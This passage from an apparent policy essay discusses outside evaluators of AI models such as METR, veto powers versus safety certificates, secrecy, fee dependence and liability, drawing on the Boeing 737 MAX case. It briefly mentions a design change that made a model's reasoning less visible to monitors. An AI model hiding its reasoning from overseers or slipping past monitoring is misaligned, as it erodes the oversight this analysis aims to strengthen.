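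Finding a flaw is easier than certifying that there are none, because a reviewer who fails to break a monitoring system may have run out of time. So the record supports giving outsiders the power to stop a model when they find a specific problem. It gives less reason to trust a general certificate of safety, however many reviewers sign it. A regulator could reasonably start with the narrower power and add to it as its staff gain experience.

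### Secrets and money

Developers worry that evaluators might pass information to a competitor, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR keeps the work of its team embedded at Anthropic from the rest of its staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Outside evaluators can also be easier targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

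But some secrets are evidence about safety. The reported design change that made Astra's thinking less visible was a change to the model's architecture, a category of information that METR normally can't see at Anthropic. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review. So the company decides when outsiders need to know about a design that might weaken their main way of detecting trouble. A regulator with legal access, and criminal penalties for leaks, would be better placed to see such a design.

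Reviewers who depend on developers' fees will hesitate to offend them, and Boeing's experience suggests that formal independence won't solve this. METR looks fairly safe from this pressure, since it is a nonprofit and reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August, but it still needs the companies' permission for access. CNA reports that experts think letting companies choose their own reviewers threatens independence. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, so nothing obliges the company to keep an evaluator it has come to dislike.

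If the law required developers to pay into a common fund and a regulator assigned the evaluators, no evaluator would depend on the company under review for work. The regulator could be captured too, as the FAA partly was, but developers would have to win over a public agency instead of just declining to renew an evaluator's contract.

### Who answers for a mistake

An outside veto could let everyone involved blame someone else. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA could both say that the certification process had followed the rules. At an AI company, an engineer who expects METR to catch a flaw may search for it less carefully, and a chief executive could present a regulator's lack of objection as proof that the company's model was safe.

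Amodei's rule on liability deals with part of this, because a developer that had followed every regulation could still be held liable for carelessness. The law could go further and let the regulator refuse a release but never certify one, so a company that advertised its model as government-approved would be making a false claim. The chief executive would still have to sign for the remaining risk, with the outside reviewer's objections attached.
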